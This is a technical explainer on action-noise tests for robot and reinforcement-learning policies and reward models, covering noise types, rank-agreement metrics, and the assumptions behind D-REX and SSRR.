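# Action noise as a test of policies and reward models: when the ranking of policies survives

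## What an action-noise test measures

An action-noise test measures how well a trained controller, such as the program that moves a simulated robot, performs when its actions are corrupted by random errors. The tester introduces the errors and compares the result with a run on clean actions. Repeating this at several noise strengths gives a curve of performance against noise. Testing several controllers gives a curve for each, and most of the difficulty is in comparing the curves.

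One reason to run such tests is to check robustness, since real motors never execute a command exactly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, model the difference between the intended and the executed action as random noise. Another reason is to get ranked data without labelling, since more noise usually means worse behaviour. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) built their D-REX method on that idea in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. A third is to check a learned reward function when there is no true reward to compare it with, which is the usual situation according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

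### A walking robot

Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a common benchmark, has all the parts that such a test needs. It simulates a robot with a torso and two legs moving in a vertical plane. The robot's *state* is a list of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, and the velocities of all these parts. An *action* is a list of six torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

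After each action the simulator gives a reward: 1 for being upright, plus the robot's forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. A step lasts 0.008 seconds. The episode ends after 1,000 steps (eight seconds), or earlier if the torso's height goes outside the range 0.8 to 2.0 or the torso tilts by more than one radian, about 57 degrees.

A *rollout* is one episode run with a given policy, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. A robot that walks at 2 metres per second for the full eight seconds earns just under 3,000. If it falls at step 300, it earns just under 900, less than the 1,000 or so it would earn by balancing on the spot. The torque penalty is at most 0.006 per step, so noise lowers the return almost entirely by making the robot fall or slow down.

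Because rollouts vary, testers average the return over many of them and write the average as J. Many papers also discount rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ just below 1. This makes late failures harder to detect. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 300 counts for about 5% of its undiscounted value, so a policy that tends to fall at that point scores almost as high as one that never falls.

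Two common ways to train a policy are reinforcement learning and *behavioural cloning*. In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error on the reward. In behavioural cloning, a programmer collects demonstrations of good walking and trains the policy by supervised learning to output the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Cloning needs no reward, but it has a known weakness: small mistakes lead the robot into states that the demonstrations never covered, where the policy has no demonstrated action to imitate.

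The walking formula above is the *ground-truth reward*, which defines the task. Outside benchmarks there is often no such formula, so engineers use a *reward model*, a function that stands in for the ground-truth reward. They might write it by hand or fit it to people's judgements about which of two rollouts looks better.

### One noisy episode

Suppose the robot is in mid-stride and the policy outputs six torques, including 0.4 for the left thigh. The noise changes these torques before they reach the motors. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) gives the same order for action perturbations in general: state, intended action, perturbed action, next state.

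The noise can take two basic forms. With replacement noise, the tester chooses a noise level ε and replaces the policy's action with a uniformly random one with probability ε, so a thigh torque of 0.4 might become −0.7. With additive noise, the tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each torque, so 0.4 might become 0.46.

The replaced action swings the thigh back instead of forward, and 0.008 seconds later the torso leans slightly further than it would have. The policy has not changed, but its input has, so its next output will differ too, and may correct the lean or make it worse. From this step on, the noisy episode passes through different states than the same episode without noise, even at steps where no action is replaced. At ε = 0.1, about 100 of 1,000 actions are random, and the chance that none of the first 50 is random is about 0.5%, so the two episodes usually diverge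 early.

A noise test therefore measures both the direct damage of bad actions and the policy's skill at recovering from the states they lead to. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) comes close to isolating recovery. It tested agents that follow written directions through a building, forcing them to take their own least likely action in each of the first three steps and then letting them choose freely. The paper's own method lost 9.99 points on SPL, a score that combines success with path length, while the baseline lost 22.20. The three forced steps do some damage directly, and the least likely action may not be equally bad for both agents, but a difference of 12 points after such a short disturbance suggests that much of the loss came later.

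How far an early error spreads also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues derive a worst-case upper bound on the return lost to additive noise. They write the executed action as a = π(s) + ξ, where π(s) is the policy's output and ξ the Gaussian error, and assume that the dynamics stretch a small difference by at most a factor L per step. The bound contains the term L^H, where H is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, this term is about 21,000 if L = 1.01 and less than 0.0001 if L = 0.99. The first figure is no guide to actual losses, because the return itself has a ceiling, but the gap between the two figures explains why the same σ can be harmless in one task and severely reduce the return in another.

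### Three questions that are easy to confuse

J(π, ε) is the average ground-truth return of policy π at noise level ε. A tester might want to know any of the following.

- *Degradation.* Does J(π, ε) fall as ε rises, for one policy π?
- *Stability of the order.* If policy A beats policy B without noise, does J(A, ε) stay above J(B, ε) at every noise level in the test?
- *Reward-model agreement.* Does a reward model put the noisy copies of one policy in the same order as the ground-truth reward would?

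A yes to one of these does not imply a yes to another.

If walker A's score drops from 4,000 to 900 between ε = 0 and ε = 0.2, while walker B's drops from 3,000 to 1,800, both degrade and their order flips. Robot benchmarks show similar patterns. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven robot policies on 40 manipulation tasks, first clean and then under 22 kinds of disturbance. Two policies, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, tied at 95.00% success on clean runs, then averaged 57.38% and 49.67% under disturbance. CogACT started one point behind them at 94.00% and finished ahead of both at 58.33%. I would not put much weight on that reversal, because each clean score rests on 200 episodes, so one point is two episodes. The averages are also weak evidence about action noise in particular, since only three of the 22 disturbances act on the actions. They do show that policies with nearly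 equal clean scores can differ greatly in robustness.

The order of policies can also stay the same even when noise doesn't make the policies worse. For example, two maze robots might sometimes wedge themselves into a corner and push at the wall until time runs out. A little noise knocks them loose, so both returns go up. If one robot stays ahead throughout, the order is stable.

A reward model can fail even when the policies and the noise behave as expected. For example, a designer might subtract 1 point per step to encourage the walker to move faster. Noisier copies fall sooner, lose fewer points, and so get higher scores. Their true returns decline steadily with noise, so the reward model ranks them in exactly the reverse order. A model that instead gives 1 point per step for staying upright, and nothing for speed, ranks the copies correctly if more noise makes them fall sooner. But it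 gives a robot that walks the same score as one that stands still if both stay upright equally long, so ranking noisy copies correctly does not guarantee that it will rank other policies correctly.

When the ground-truth reward is unknown, someone testing a reward model cannot compute the true order of the noisy copies and has to assume that more noise makes a copy worse. If that assumption is false, the test penalizes a reward model for ranking the copies correctly. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) found that the ground-truth reward scored 0.83 against a noise series in a grid-world task, on a scale where 1 is full agreement, while a slightly corrupted version of it scored 0.91.

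### Scoring the agreement between two orders

Answering each of the three questions requires comparing two orderings of the same K items. The items may be different policies, ranked with and without noise, or noisy copies of one policy, ranked under two reward functions. Three scores are common for this comparison, and a small example shows how they differ.

Suppose a test records how often each of four walkers stays upright for the full eight seconds. Without noise, the shares are 0.90 for A, 0.80 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for D. At some noise level, they become 0.60, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.10, so the adjacent pair B and C swaps places in the ranking.

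*Spearman's ρ* works on the ranks. With d as the difference between an item's two ranks, and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1)).

Here B and C each moved one place, so Σd² = 2, and K(K² − 1) = 4 × 15 = 60. That gives ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Identical orders give ρ = 1, and reversed orders give ρ = −1.

*Kendall's τ* is the number of pairs in the same order in both lists, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four walkers form six pairs. Five are in the same order in both lists and one (B and C) is not, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Kendall's τ also ranges from −1 to 1. A variant called τ_b corrects for ties.

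Neither score takes account of how far apart the swapped walkers were. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, objected to this in their own setting, where they wanted to know whether a simulator ranks robot policies as real trials do. Swapping two policies of almost equal quality may be nothing but measurement noise, whereas swapping a good one with a poor one is a real failure, and a rank correlation can give both the same mark. Their alternative is the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV. One of the two lists serves as the reference. For each policy, the tester looks at every other policy that the second list puts on the wrong side of it, and notes the largest performance gap to any of them in the reference list. If there is no such policy, the entry is zero. The MMRV is the average of these entries:

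MMRV = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · [1 if the lists order i and j differently, otherwise 0],

where R is performance in the reference list. Lower is better, and 0 means no violation. With the noise-free shares as reference, B and C each have an entry of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, A and D have zero, and the MMRV is 0.60/4 = 0.15.

The same four walkers with a different adjacent pair swapped give the following.

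| Swapped pair | Gap without noise | ρ | τ | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| C and D | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.025 |

MMRV is not symmetric. If the noisy shares serve as the reference, the gap between B and C is only 0.05 and the MMRV drops from 0.15 to 0.025, so a tester has to state which list is the reference. MMRV also has the same units as the performance measure. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) notes that it lies between 0 and 1 for success rates, but for walker returns it could run into the hundreds.

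The rank correlations have a different weakness: they are coarse for short lists. Four items have 24 possible orders, and four of those have a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.80 or more with any given order, so a random order reaches 0.80 one time in six. With 20 items, a single adjacent swap lowers ρ only from 1 to about 0.998.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports all three scores for one comparison. Six robot policies were ranked by success in 90 real sessions each, and again by success in videos that a predictive model generated from the same starting points. Spearman's ρ was 0.956, τ_b was 0.929 and the MMRV was 0.002. The model did not reverse any pair of policies, though the correlations alone might suggest that it had. The MMRV comes from a single predicted tie between two policies that differed by one success in 90. The strict inequality in the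 formula counts such a tie against only one of the two policies, so the MMRV is 1/90 divided by six, or about 0.002.

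## Choosing the kind of noise and its scale

The result of an action-noise test depends heavily on which noise the tester picks. In *Beyond Conservatism*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested simulated two-legged runners trained on demonstrations with their method, RECON. Adding small Gaussian noise to the actions lowered the average return by 4%, from 594 to 573. Delaying the actions by one or two steps lowered it by 69%, to 185. On a task where a robot arm had to open a drawer, the noise and the delay each lowered the success rate by only 3.3 percentage points.

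In the formulas below, ã is the action that reaches the motors in place of the policy's action π(s). Each component of an action lies between −1 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Replacement by a random action

With u as the uniformly random action, replacement noise is

ã = u with probability ε, and ã = π(s) otherwise.

Replacing the policy's action with a uniformly random one, with probability ε, imitates a rare but severe fault such as a corrupted command. If the task has n discrete actions, the random draw sometimes matches the policy's own choice, so the action changes with probability ε(1 − 1/n). With four actions and ε = 0.2, that is 15% of steps. With continuous torques, the draw almost never matches the policy's output, so the action changes with probability close to ε.

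At ε = 1 every policy becomes the same uniformly random policy, so all curves of J(π, ε) end at the same point. Brown and colleagues used this noise for D-REX, with 20 levels evenly spaced from 0 to just below 1 on robot tasks and five levels from 0.02 to 1 on Atari games.

### Added Gaussian noise

With a clip that keeps each action within its range, additive noise is

ã = clip(π(s) + ξ, −1, 1), with ξ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

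The clip function moves any value outside the range back to the nearest limit. This noise imitates an imprecise motor.

Clipping makes the effective noise depend on the policy. If the policy outputs a torque of 0 and σ is 0.1, the errors average out. If it outputs a torque of 1, the maximum, clipping removes the errors that would raise the torque and leaves those that lower it, so the average torque falls to about 0.96. A policy that runs its motors at full torque therefore gets less noise than one that uses small torques at the same σ, but it also loses a little torque on average.

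As σ grows, nearly every torque ends up at one of its limits. With an intended torque of 0.4 and σ = 10, the motor receives 1 in 48% of steps, −1 in 44%, and something in between in 8%. As σ approaches infinity, each torque becomes −1 or 1 with equal probability. The original policy then has no effect, as with ε = 1, but the resulting random policy is different and incurs a larger control penalty. The squares of six torques at their limits sum to 6, while those of six uniform draws sum to 2 on average. Walker2D subtracts 0.001 times this sum from the reward at each step, so the difference is 4 points over 1,000 steps and hardly matters. In a task with a coefficient of 0.1, it would be 400 points.

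The two kinds of noise are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues describe D-REX as adding Gaussian noise, and they use Gaussian noise in the baseline they modelled on it, but D-REX used uniform replacement. The ground-truth reward's score of 0.83 in their grid world is therefore a result for Gaussian noise, and D-REX's own noise might have given a different score. The grid world's actions are also discrete moves rather than torques, so there is no quantity to add noise to directly. A tester could add the noise to the scores the policy uses to pick its move, and a very large σ would then make the move uniformly random. Numbering the moves and adding noise to the number would instead favour the first and last moves on the list.

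Gaussian errors can also be correlated over time. In Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, each error starts from the previous one and drifts back towards zero, so the disturbance pushes in one direction for a while, as a gust of wind does. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares this correlated noise with independent noise at equal scales. It uses noise for exploration during training, so its figures don't measure robustness, but they show that two kinds of noise can have different effects at the same scale. At a scale of 0.5, the learning algorithm SAC reached 1,464 on the Hopper task with correlated noise and 1,108 with independent noise. On Half-Cheetah, it reached 1,102 with correlated noise and 1,413 with independent noise.

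### Repeated and delayed actions

Atari games are deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves. To prevent this, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced *sticky actions*. At each time step the game executes the previous action again with probability ς:

ãₜ = ãₜ₋₁ with probability ς, and ãₜ = π(sₜ) otherwise.

If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, the old one runs for k extra steps with probability ς^k(1 − ς). At ς = 0.25, the average delay is a third of a step. Many agents choose an action only once every few frames, but the game applies the stickiness at each frame until the new action takes effect. With four frames per choice, the old action lasts through all four only 0.4% of the time, so the same ς has a much weaker effect than it does on a controller that chooses at every step. The software framework *Dopamine* (2018) has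 sticky actions on by default. They usually lowered scores in its experiments, although the agent Rainbow seemed to do better with them on Space Invaders.

A fixed delay of d steps, ãₜ = π(sₜ₋d), simulates slow communication or computation. The policy still chooses every action, but bases it on the state d steps earlier.

Even at its maximum, neither perturbation makes the policy random. At ς = 1 the first action repeats at every step, and with a delay as long as the episode, none of the policy's actions take effect before it ends. In both cases all policies behave alike, provided that the environment sets the starting action.

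### Offsets, scaling and impulses

Adding a constant offset, ã = clip(π(s) + b, −1, 1), simulates a miscalibrated joint. Scaling the action, ã = kπ(s) with k below 1, simulates a weak motor, and at k = 0 every policy applies zero torque.

An offset can leave the differences between policies intact. If two policies output torques of 0.4 and 0.1, an offset of 0.3 turns these into 0.7 and 0.4, and the gap is unchanged. An offset of 2 would hold that torque at the limit of 1 for both policies, but if it acts on only one joint, the policy still controls the other five. A policy can also counteract an offset, because the next state reflects its effect. The curves in tests with offsets therefore need not meet at a common end point.

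An impulse adds an error m at a single step t₀, like a shove. Even if it is the largest that the action range allows, the policy still controls the other 999 steps of a 1,000-step episode, so an impulse is the most direct test of recovery. But the result depends on t₀, because a walker in mid-stride may fall from a push that it would absorb with both feet on the ground. A tester who uses only one t₀ may be measuring where each policy is in its stride.

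### A worst-case opponent

Random noise rarely disturbs a policy when it is most vulnerable, so an opponent that tries to do so gives a stricter test. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two models of such an opponent, each with a strength α between 0 and 1. In both, the opponent's policy π̄ minimizes the return of the tested policy π.

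- *Probabilistic model.* The opponent acts instead of the policy with probability α, so the mixed policy is (1 − α)π(a | s) + απ̄(a | s). They compare this to a sudden push.
- *Noisy model.* The opponent's action ā blends into the policy's action a at every step: ã = (1 − α)a + αā. They compare this to a constant force, such as the one that extra weight would cause.

Suppose α = 0.1 and the policy outputs a torque of 0.4. In the probabilistic model, the motor receives exactly 0.4 on an average of nine steps out of ten and the most harmful torque, perhaps −1, on the rest. In the noisy model, it receives 0.36 plus or minus at most 0.1 at every step, so the torque stays between 0.26 and 0.46. At α = 1, the opponent chooses every action in both models, so every policy gets the lowest return that the task allows.

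Uniform replacement is the special case of the probabilistic model in which π̄ picks actions at random. A perfect opponent does at least as much damage as a random one, so the worst-case return at α = 0.1 is at most J(π, 0.1). In practice a tester has to train the opponent, and a badly trained one makes the policy look more robust than it is. Tessler and colleagues trained policies against opponents, then tested them by changing the robot's mass and replacing actions at random with increasing probability.

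The two models can also have different optimal policies. The probabilistic model always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in the noisy model the best policy may have to randomise, because its action is combined with an opponent's and the opponent can exploit an action it can predict.

### Why equal noise levels are not equally severe

A σ of 0.1 is 5% of the range for a torque between −1 and 1, but 12.5% for one between −0.4 and 0.4. Stating σ as a share of the range accounts for this difference, but doesn't solve the harder parts of choosing the noise.

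**Episode length.** The expected number of replaced actions is ε times the number of steps. At ε = 0.05, that is 2.5 actions in a 50-step episode and 50 in a 1,000-step episode. The chance that no action is replaced is 8% in the short episode and practically zero in the long one. If a single bad action is enough to fail the task, the same ε leaves some successes in short episodes and none in long ones.

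The effect of a given ε or σ depends on the control frequency. Walker2D takes 125 actions per second, so ε = 0.05 causes about six faults per second, each lasting 8 milliseconds. With the same ε, a robot arm that takes 20 actions per second has about one fault per second, lasting 50 milliseconds. Both are under random control for the same share of the time, but a heavy limb barely moves in 8 milliseconds. Independent Gaussian errors also average out faster at high frequency. Over a tenth of a second, the mean error has a standard deviation of about 0.28σ for the walker and 0.71σ for the arm.

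**Number of components.** A tester can replace the whole action at once or decide separately whether to replace each component. If an action has six torques and each is replaced with probability 0.1, at least one torque changes in 47% of steps, compared with 10% if the whole action is replaced with that probability.

**Several actions at once.** Many recent robot policies output a *chunk* of actions and execute it without checking the state in between. If noise replaces one random action in a chunk of ten, the robot executes another 4.5 planned actions on average before the policy can respond. Noise can also replace whole chunks. At ε = 0.05 over 1,000 steps, this replaces 50 actions on average, the same as replacing actions individually, but they fall in about five blocks of ten consecutive actions.

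Even after all these corrections, policies differ in how much noise they tolerate. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), which introduced SSRR, concludes from measured curves that the relation between noise and performance depends on the environment and the policy. A noise level that has only a mild effect on one policy may ruin another's performance, which is a reason to choose levels by their effect on performance.

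The same caution applies to comparisons between actions and other parts of the system. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, found that learned controllers withstood disturbances to their actions better than disturbances to their observations or to the dynamics. A policy that does well in an action-noise test may therefore not be robust in general. But torque errors and sensor errors have no common unit, so the finding depends partly on the sizes chosen for each.

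### Two protocols from 2026

The RECON tests use low noise throughout. They consist of Gaussian noise with σ of 0.05 and 0.10, delays of one and two steps, and nine further disturbances. Four of the nine act on the actions:

- two single-step impulses at step 50, of size 0.15 and 0.30,
- dropout of each action component with probability 0.10,
- scaling of all actions by 0.85.

The other five change the robot's mass, the friction or both. The published results average all nine into one column, so that column does not isolate the action tests. They also average the two values of σ, so readers can't tell whether performance fell from the smaller value to the larger.

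*Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) sets the noise separately for each task. It uses policies that emit chunks of ten actions and puts four *wrappers* around them. A wrapper is a piece of code that alters a policy's output. The "noised" wrapper adds Gaussian errors to every action. The other three each act with a set probability per chunk. "Laggy" repeats the previous chunk, "slow" multiplies the chunk by a factor, and "shift" adds an offset to one action component.

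| Task | Noised (σ) | Laggy (probability) | Slow (factor, probability) | Shift (offset, probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering between pillars | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.005, 0.5 |
| Entering a code on a keypad | 0.015 | 0.30 | 2.0, 0.5 | 0.005, 0.5 |
| Placing a can | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.20, 0.5 |

The values of σ differ by a factor of 30, presumably in large part because the tasks measure actions in different units. The keypad entry for "slow" is a factor of 2.0, which doubles the motion, although the paper defines the factor as below 1. Anyone who repeats the test should check whether the motion was meant to be doubled or reduced.

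The laggy wrapper also shows that a perturbation can be harmless. Sun and colleagues built a detector for unusual actions that caught every noised chunk but only 34% of the repeated ones. Their explanation is that a repeated chunk can still suit the current situation. A repeat probability of 0.20 may therefore mean far fewer than 20% harmful chunks.

### A table for choosing

| Aim | Noise | Policy at the maximum | State with the result |
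|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade any policy to one known end point | Uniform replacement, ε | Uniformly random | Steps per episode; whole action or per component |
| Imitate imprecise motors | Clipped Gaussian, σ | Random, with every component at a limit | σ as a share of the range; control frequency; correlation over time |
| Imitate slow communication | Delay d or repeats ς | Starting action throughout | Delay in milliseconds; frames or actions per choice |
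| Imitate miscalibration | Offset b | Affected component pinned, the rest unchanged | Which components; clipping |
| Imitate weak motors | Scaling k | No motion | k; share of steps affected |
| Test recovery from a shove | Impulse m at step t₀ | Unchanged except at one step | Size, direction and several values of t₀ |
| Bound the damage from bad luck | Opponent, α | Opponent alone | Which model; how the opponent was trained |

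## Checking that one policy gets worse as noise grows

Copies of a policy with increasing noise form a valid ranking only if each copy is worse than the one before. D-REX depends on this assumption and presents both measurements and an attempted proof. The measurements support a coarse version of the assumption, but the proof does not establish the assumption itself, which is false for some policies.

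### How D-REX turns noise into a ranking

D-REX starts from demonstrations that come with no rewards and no rankings. It has five steps:

1. Train a clone of the demonstrator by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels ε.
3. Take pairs of rollouts from different levels and label the one with less noise as better.
4. Fit a reward model to these labels.
5. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning on the reward model.

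In step 4, a neural network assigns a reward to each state, and Rᵢ is the sum of these rewards over rollout i. The model gives e^Rᵢ / (e^Rᵢ + e^Rⱼ) as the probability that rollout i is better than rollout j. Training adjusts the network to make the labels as probable as possible. Features that are common in low-noise rollouts and rare in noisy ones therefore get high rewards.

Brown and colleagues deliberately used mediocre demonstrators, agents whose training they had stopped partway. They took one 1,000-step demonstration for each of two robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, Hopper and Half-Cheetah, and ten demonstrations for each of seven Atari games. They then ran each MuJoCo clone five times at each of 20 noise levels and each Atari clone 20 times at each of five levels, for a total of 100 rollouts per task.

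The clones' average return fell almost monotonically as the noise level ε rose, until it reached that of a uniformly random policy. The final policies beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, counting the best of three training runs. On Hopper, for example, the final policy scored 2,072 and the best demonstration 1,168. The exception was Pong, where the final policy scored −9.5 and the average demonstration 3.7. These results suggest that most labels were right, but a reward model can still work with a fair number of wrong ones.

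The Half-Cheetah clone had little room to get worse. The demonstration earned 187.7, but the clone averaged −115.9, with a standard deviation of 179.8. The task subtracts 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques at each step, so a uniformly random policy loses about 200 points per episode to this penalty alone. With such a narrow range of returns, random variation between rollouts can easily hide the decline in return as noise grows.

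### Why D-REX dropped pairs with similar noise

For the MuJoCo tasks, Brown and colleagues discarded pairs of rollouts whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because this made reward learning more stable. When the levels are 0.05 apart, this rule removes 85 of the 190 possible pairs of levels, or 45%.

The rule makes sense because D-REX ranks individual rollouts, and luck can strongly affect a single rollout. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that noise has very little effect while a robot is idle, compared with noise during a manoeuvre. The damage therefore depends on when the random actions occur.

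Suppose a task has only five critical steps, and a random action at any of them ruins it. The robot succeeds 77% of the time at ε = 0.05 and 59% of the time at ε = 0.10, so the average success rates are in the right order. If we pair one rollout from each level, only the lower-noise rollout succeeds in 32% of pairs, and only the higher-noise one succeeds in 13%. So 30% of the pairs with different outcomes get the wrong label. With noise levels of 0.05 and 0.35, that share drops to 4%.

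D-REX did not train its reward models on comparisons between noise levels as close as ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.15, so its success on MuJoCo is not evidence that a series with steps that small is correctly ordered.

### What the D-REX appendix proves

Brown and colleagues state that, with high probability, a policy's performance J falls with each increase in the noise level ε. They first count the policy's mistakes, then bound how much those mistakes lower J.

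Let β be the probability that the clone takes the optimal action. The appendix assumes that β is the same in every state, that each state has exactly one optimal action, and that the states visited are independent of each other. With |A| possible actions, the probability of a suboptimal action at noise level ε is then

p_ε = (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|.

When there are many actions, the probability of a suboptimal action at each step is close to 1 − β(1 − ε), so an episode of T steps contains about T(1 − β(1 − ε)) suboptimal actions on average. With T = 1,000 and β = 0.8, that is about 200 at ε = 0, 600 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1.

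In long episodes the actual count stays close to this average, which is where the phrase "with high probability" comes from. That phrase applies to the number of mistakes, not to J, which is an average over rollouts and therefore not random. The exact formula has slope β − 1/|A| in ε, so the number of mistakes rises with noise only if the clone picks the optimal action more often than a random policy would. This condition is missing from the approximation.

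Counting mistakes says little about the return, because one mistake may be harmless and another fatal. To connect the two, the appendix uses a result from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, who showed that a clone's errors compound and derived a bound that grows with the square of the episode length. With π* as the expert's policy, the appendix concludes that

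J(π, ε) ≤ J(π*) + T²(1 − β(1 − ε)).

The paper defines J as a return. If the expert is optimal, no policy has a higher return, so the inequality holds regardless of the noise. The inequality is informative only if J is a loss, in which case it gives an upper bound on the extra loss relative to the expert. This bound rises with ε, but that doesn't prove that the extra loss rises too. For example, the bound could rise from 50 to 100 while the extra loss falls from 40 to 30.

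The cap is also very loose. If each step costs at most 1, a 1,000-step episode costs at most 1,000, but with β = 0.8 the cap allows an extra cost of 200,000 even without noise. The cap is lower than the highest possible cost only when the policy makes fewer than one mistake per episode on average.

### An exact expression for the effect of noise

A better starting point is the *performance difference lemma*, which comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the *advantage* A^π(s, a), which is the change in expected return from taking action a once in state s and then following π, compared with following π from the start. For any two policies π and π′,

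J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^π(s, a)],

where γ is the discount factor, the states s are those that π′ visits (with later visits discounted), and the actions a are those that π′ takes there.

*RICE* (2024) applies the lemma to a mixture of a policy and a random policy, which is what replacement noise produces. The average advantage of π's own actions is zero by definition, so only the random actions contribute:

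J(π, ε) − J(π, 0) = ε/(1 − γ) · E[A^π(s, u)],

where u is a uniformly random action and the states are those that the noisy copy visits. For episodes without discounting, the sum of the average advantages over all steps replaces the average divided by 1 − γ.

If π is optimal, no action has a positive advantage in any state, so the right-hand side is never positive and noise cannot raise π's return above its noise-free value. For other policies, noise raises the return if a random action is on average better than the policy's own action in the states the noisy copy visits.

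Those states change with ε, so the curve may not be a straight line. *Muesli* (2021) splits the performance difference into a term computed on the old policy's states and a correction for the shift to new ones. At very low noise the correction is negligible, so a tester can estimate the initial slope of the curve from the states that the clean policy visits.

The result for optimal policies compares each noisy copy with the clean policy. It doesn't compare two noisy copies with each other. To get from ε₁ to a higher level ε₂, one can mix additional random actions into the copy at ε₁, with probability δ = (ε₂ − ε₁)/(1 − ε₁). The lemma then gives

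J(π, ε₂) − J(π, ε₁) = δ/(1 − γ) · E[A^(π at ε₁)(s, u)].

The advantage is now relative to the copy at ε₁, which is usually not optimal even if π is. A random action can be better than following a policy that is already noisy, and then the curve turns upward.

### An optimal policy whose curve turns upward

In one example task, every state has two actions. In the first state, one action ends the episode with a return of 0 and the other enters a risky route. The route requires four correct actions in a row. Completing it gives a return of 10, and any error ends the episode with a return of −100.

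Without noise, the optimal policy enters the route and earns 10. With noise, it takes its intended action with probability p = 1 − ε/2, because half of the random actions match the intended one. It enters with probability p and completes the route with probability p⁴, so

J = p(10p⁴ − 100(1 − p⁴)) = p(110p⁴ − 100).

| ε | Chance of entering | Average return inside the route | J |
|---|---|---|---|
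| 0 | 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | −35.5 | −31.1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | −65.2 | −48.9 |
| 0.7 | 65% | −80.4 | −52.2 |
| 1 | 50% | −93.1 | −46.6 |

The return is lowest near ε = 0.7 and then rises. Beyond that point, extra noise makes the route only slightly more dangerous but makes the policy noticeably more likely to miss the entrance and stay safe. The fully random policy gets a higher return than the copy at ε = 0.5.

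The lemma gives the same result. A random first action gains 12.1 points on average relative to the copy at ε = 0.7, because it often avoids the route. Random actions inside the route lose 6.4 points. The net gain is therefore 5.7, which matches the difference between −52.2 and −46.6 up to rounding.

Ranking these five copies from least to most noise gives the wrong order. The true order, from best to worst, is 0, 0.25, 1, 0.5, 0.7, and its Spearman correlation with the ranking by noise is only 0.70. The expected share of mistaken decisions still rises steadily with ε, as in the D-REX appendix.

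The upturn requires noise in more than one state. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that changing a policy in a single state moves its values along a straight line segment. *Geometric Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) states that one end of the segment dominates the other, so increasing the noise in that state alone can't first lower the return and then raise it. In the example, the return falls from 10 to 5 with noise in the first state alone, and from 10 to −93.1 with noise inside the route alone. It turns upward only when there is noise in both places.

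### Measured curves

Whether real tasks behave like this is an empirical question. The SSRR paper, *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, has the broadest set of measurements. It covers five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks, with five noise levels for the former and 20 for the latter. The policies were fully trained agents rather than clones. Across all of them, a four-parameter sigmoid described the decline well:

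J(ε) ≈ c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀.

Here c sets the height of the drop, k its steepness, x₀ its position and y₀ the vertical offset. The fit had an average R² of 0.996 (standard deviation 0.004), where 1 is perfect. The relation that D-REX implies averaged only 0.812 (standard deviation 0.153).

A close sigmoid fit doesn't prove that the return declines steadily. A sigmoid never changes direction, but a small upturn in the data barely lowers R². At the five noise levels that SSRR used for Atari (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), a sigmoid fits the risky-route example with an R² of about 0.994, although the return is higher at ε = 1 than at 0.5. A curve with four parameters can also closely fit most sets of five points. The MuJoCo curves are better evidence because they have 20 points each.

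The SSRR paper also explains why D-REX's implied relation fits worse. Take three rollouts with increasing noise and total rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the value of r₂ that minimises D-REX's loss is exactly halfway between them:

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2.

For fixed r₁ and r₃, the loss is lowest when r₂ is halfway between them. The two terms that contain r₂ depend on the gaps r₁ − r₂ and r₂ − r₃ in the same way, so moving r₂ away from the midpoint shrinks one gap, which raises the loss more than widening the other gap lowers it. With r₁ = 10 and r₃ = 0, the middle rollout gets a reward of 5 whether its noise level is 0.01 or 0.5.

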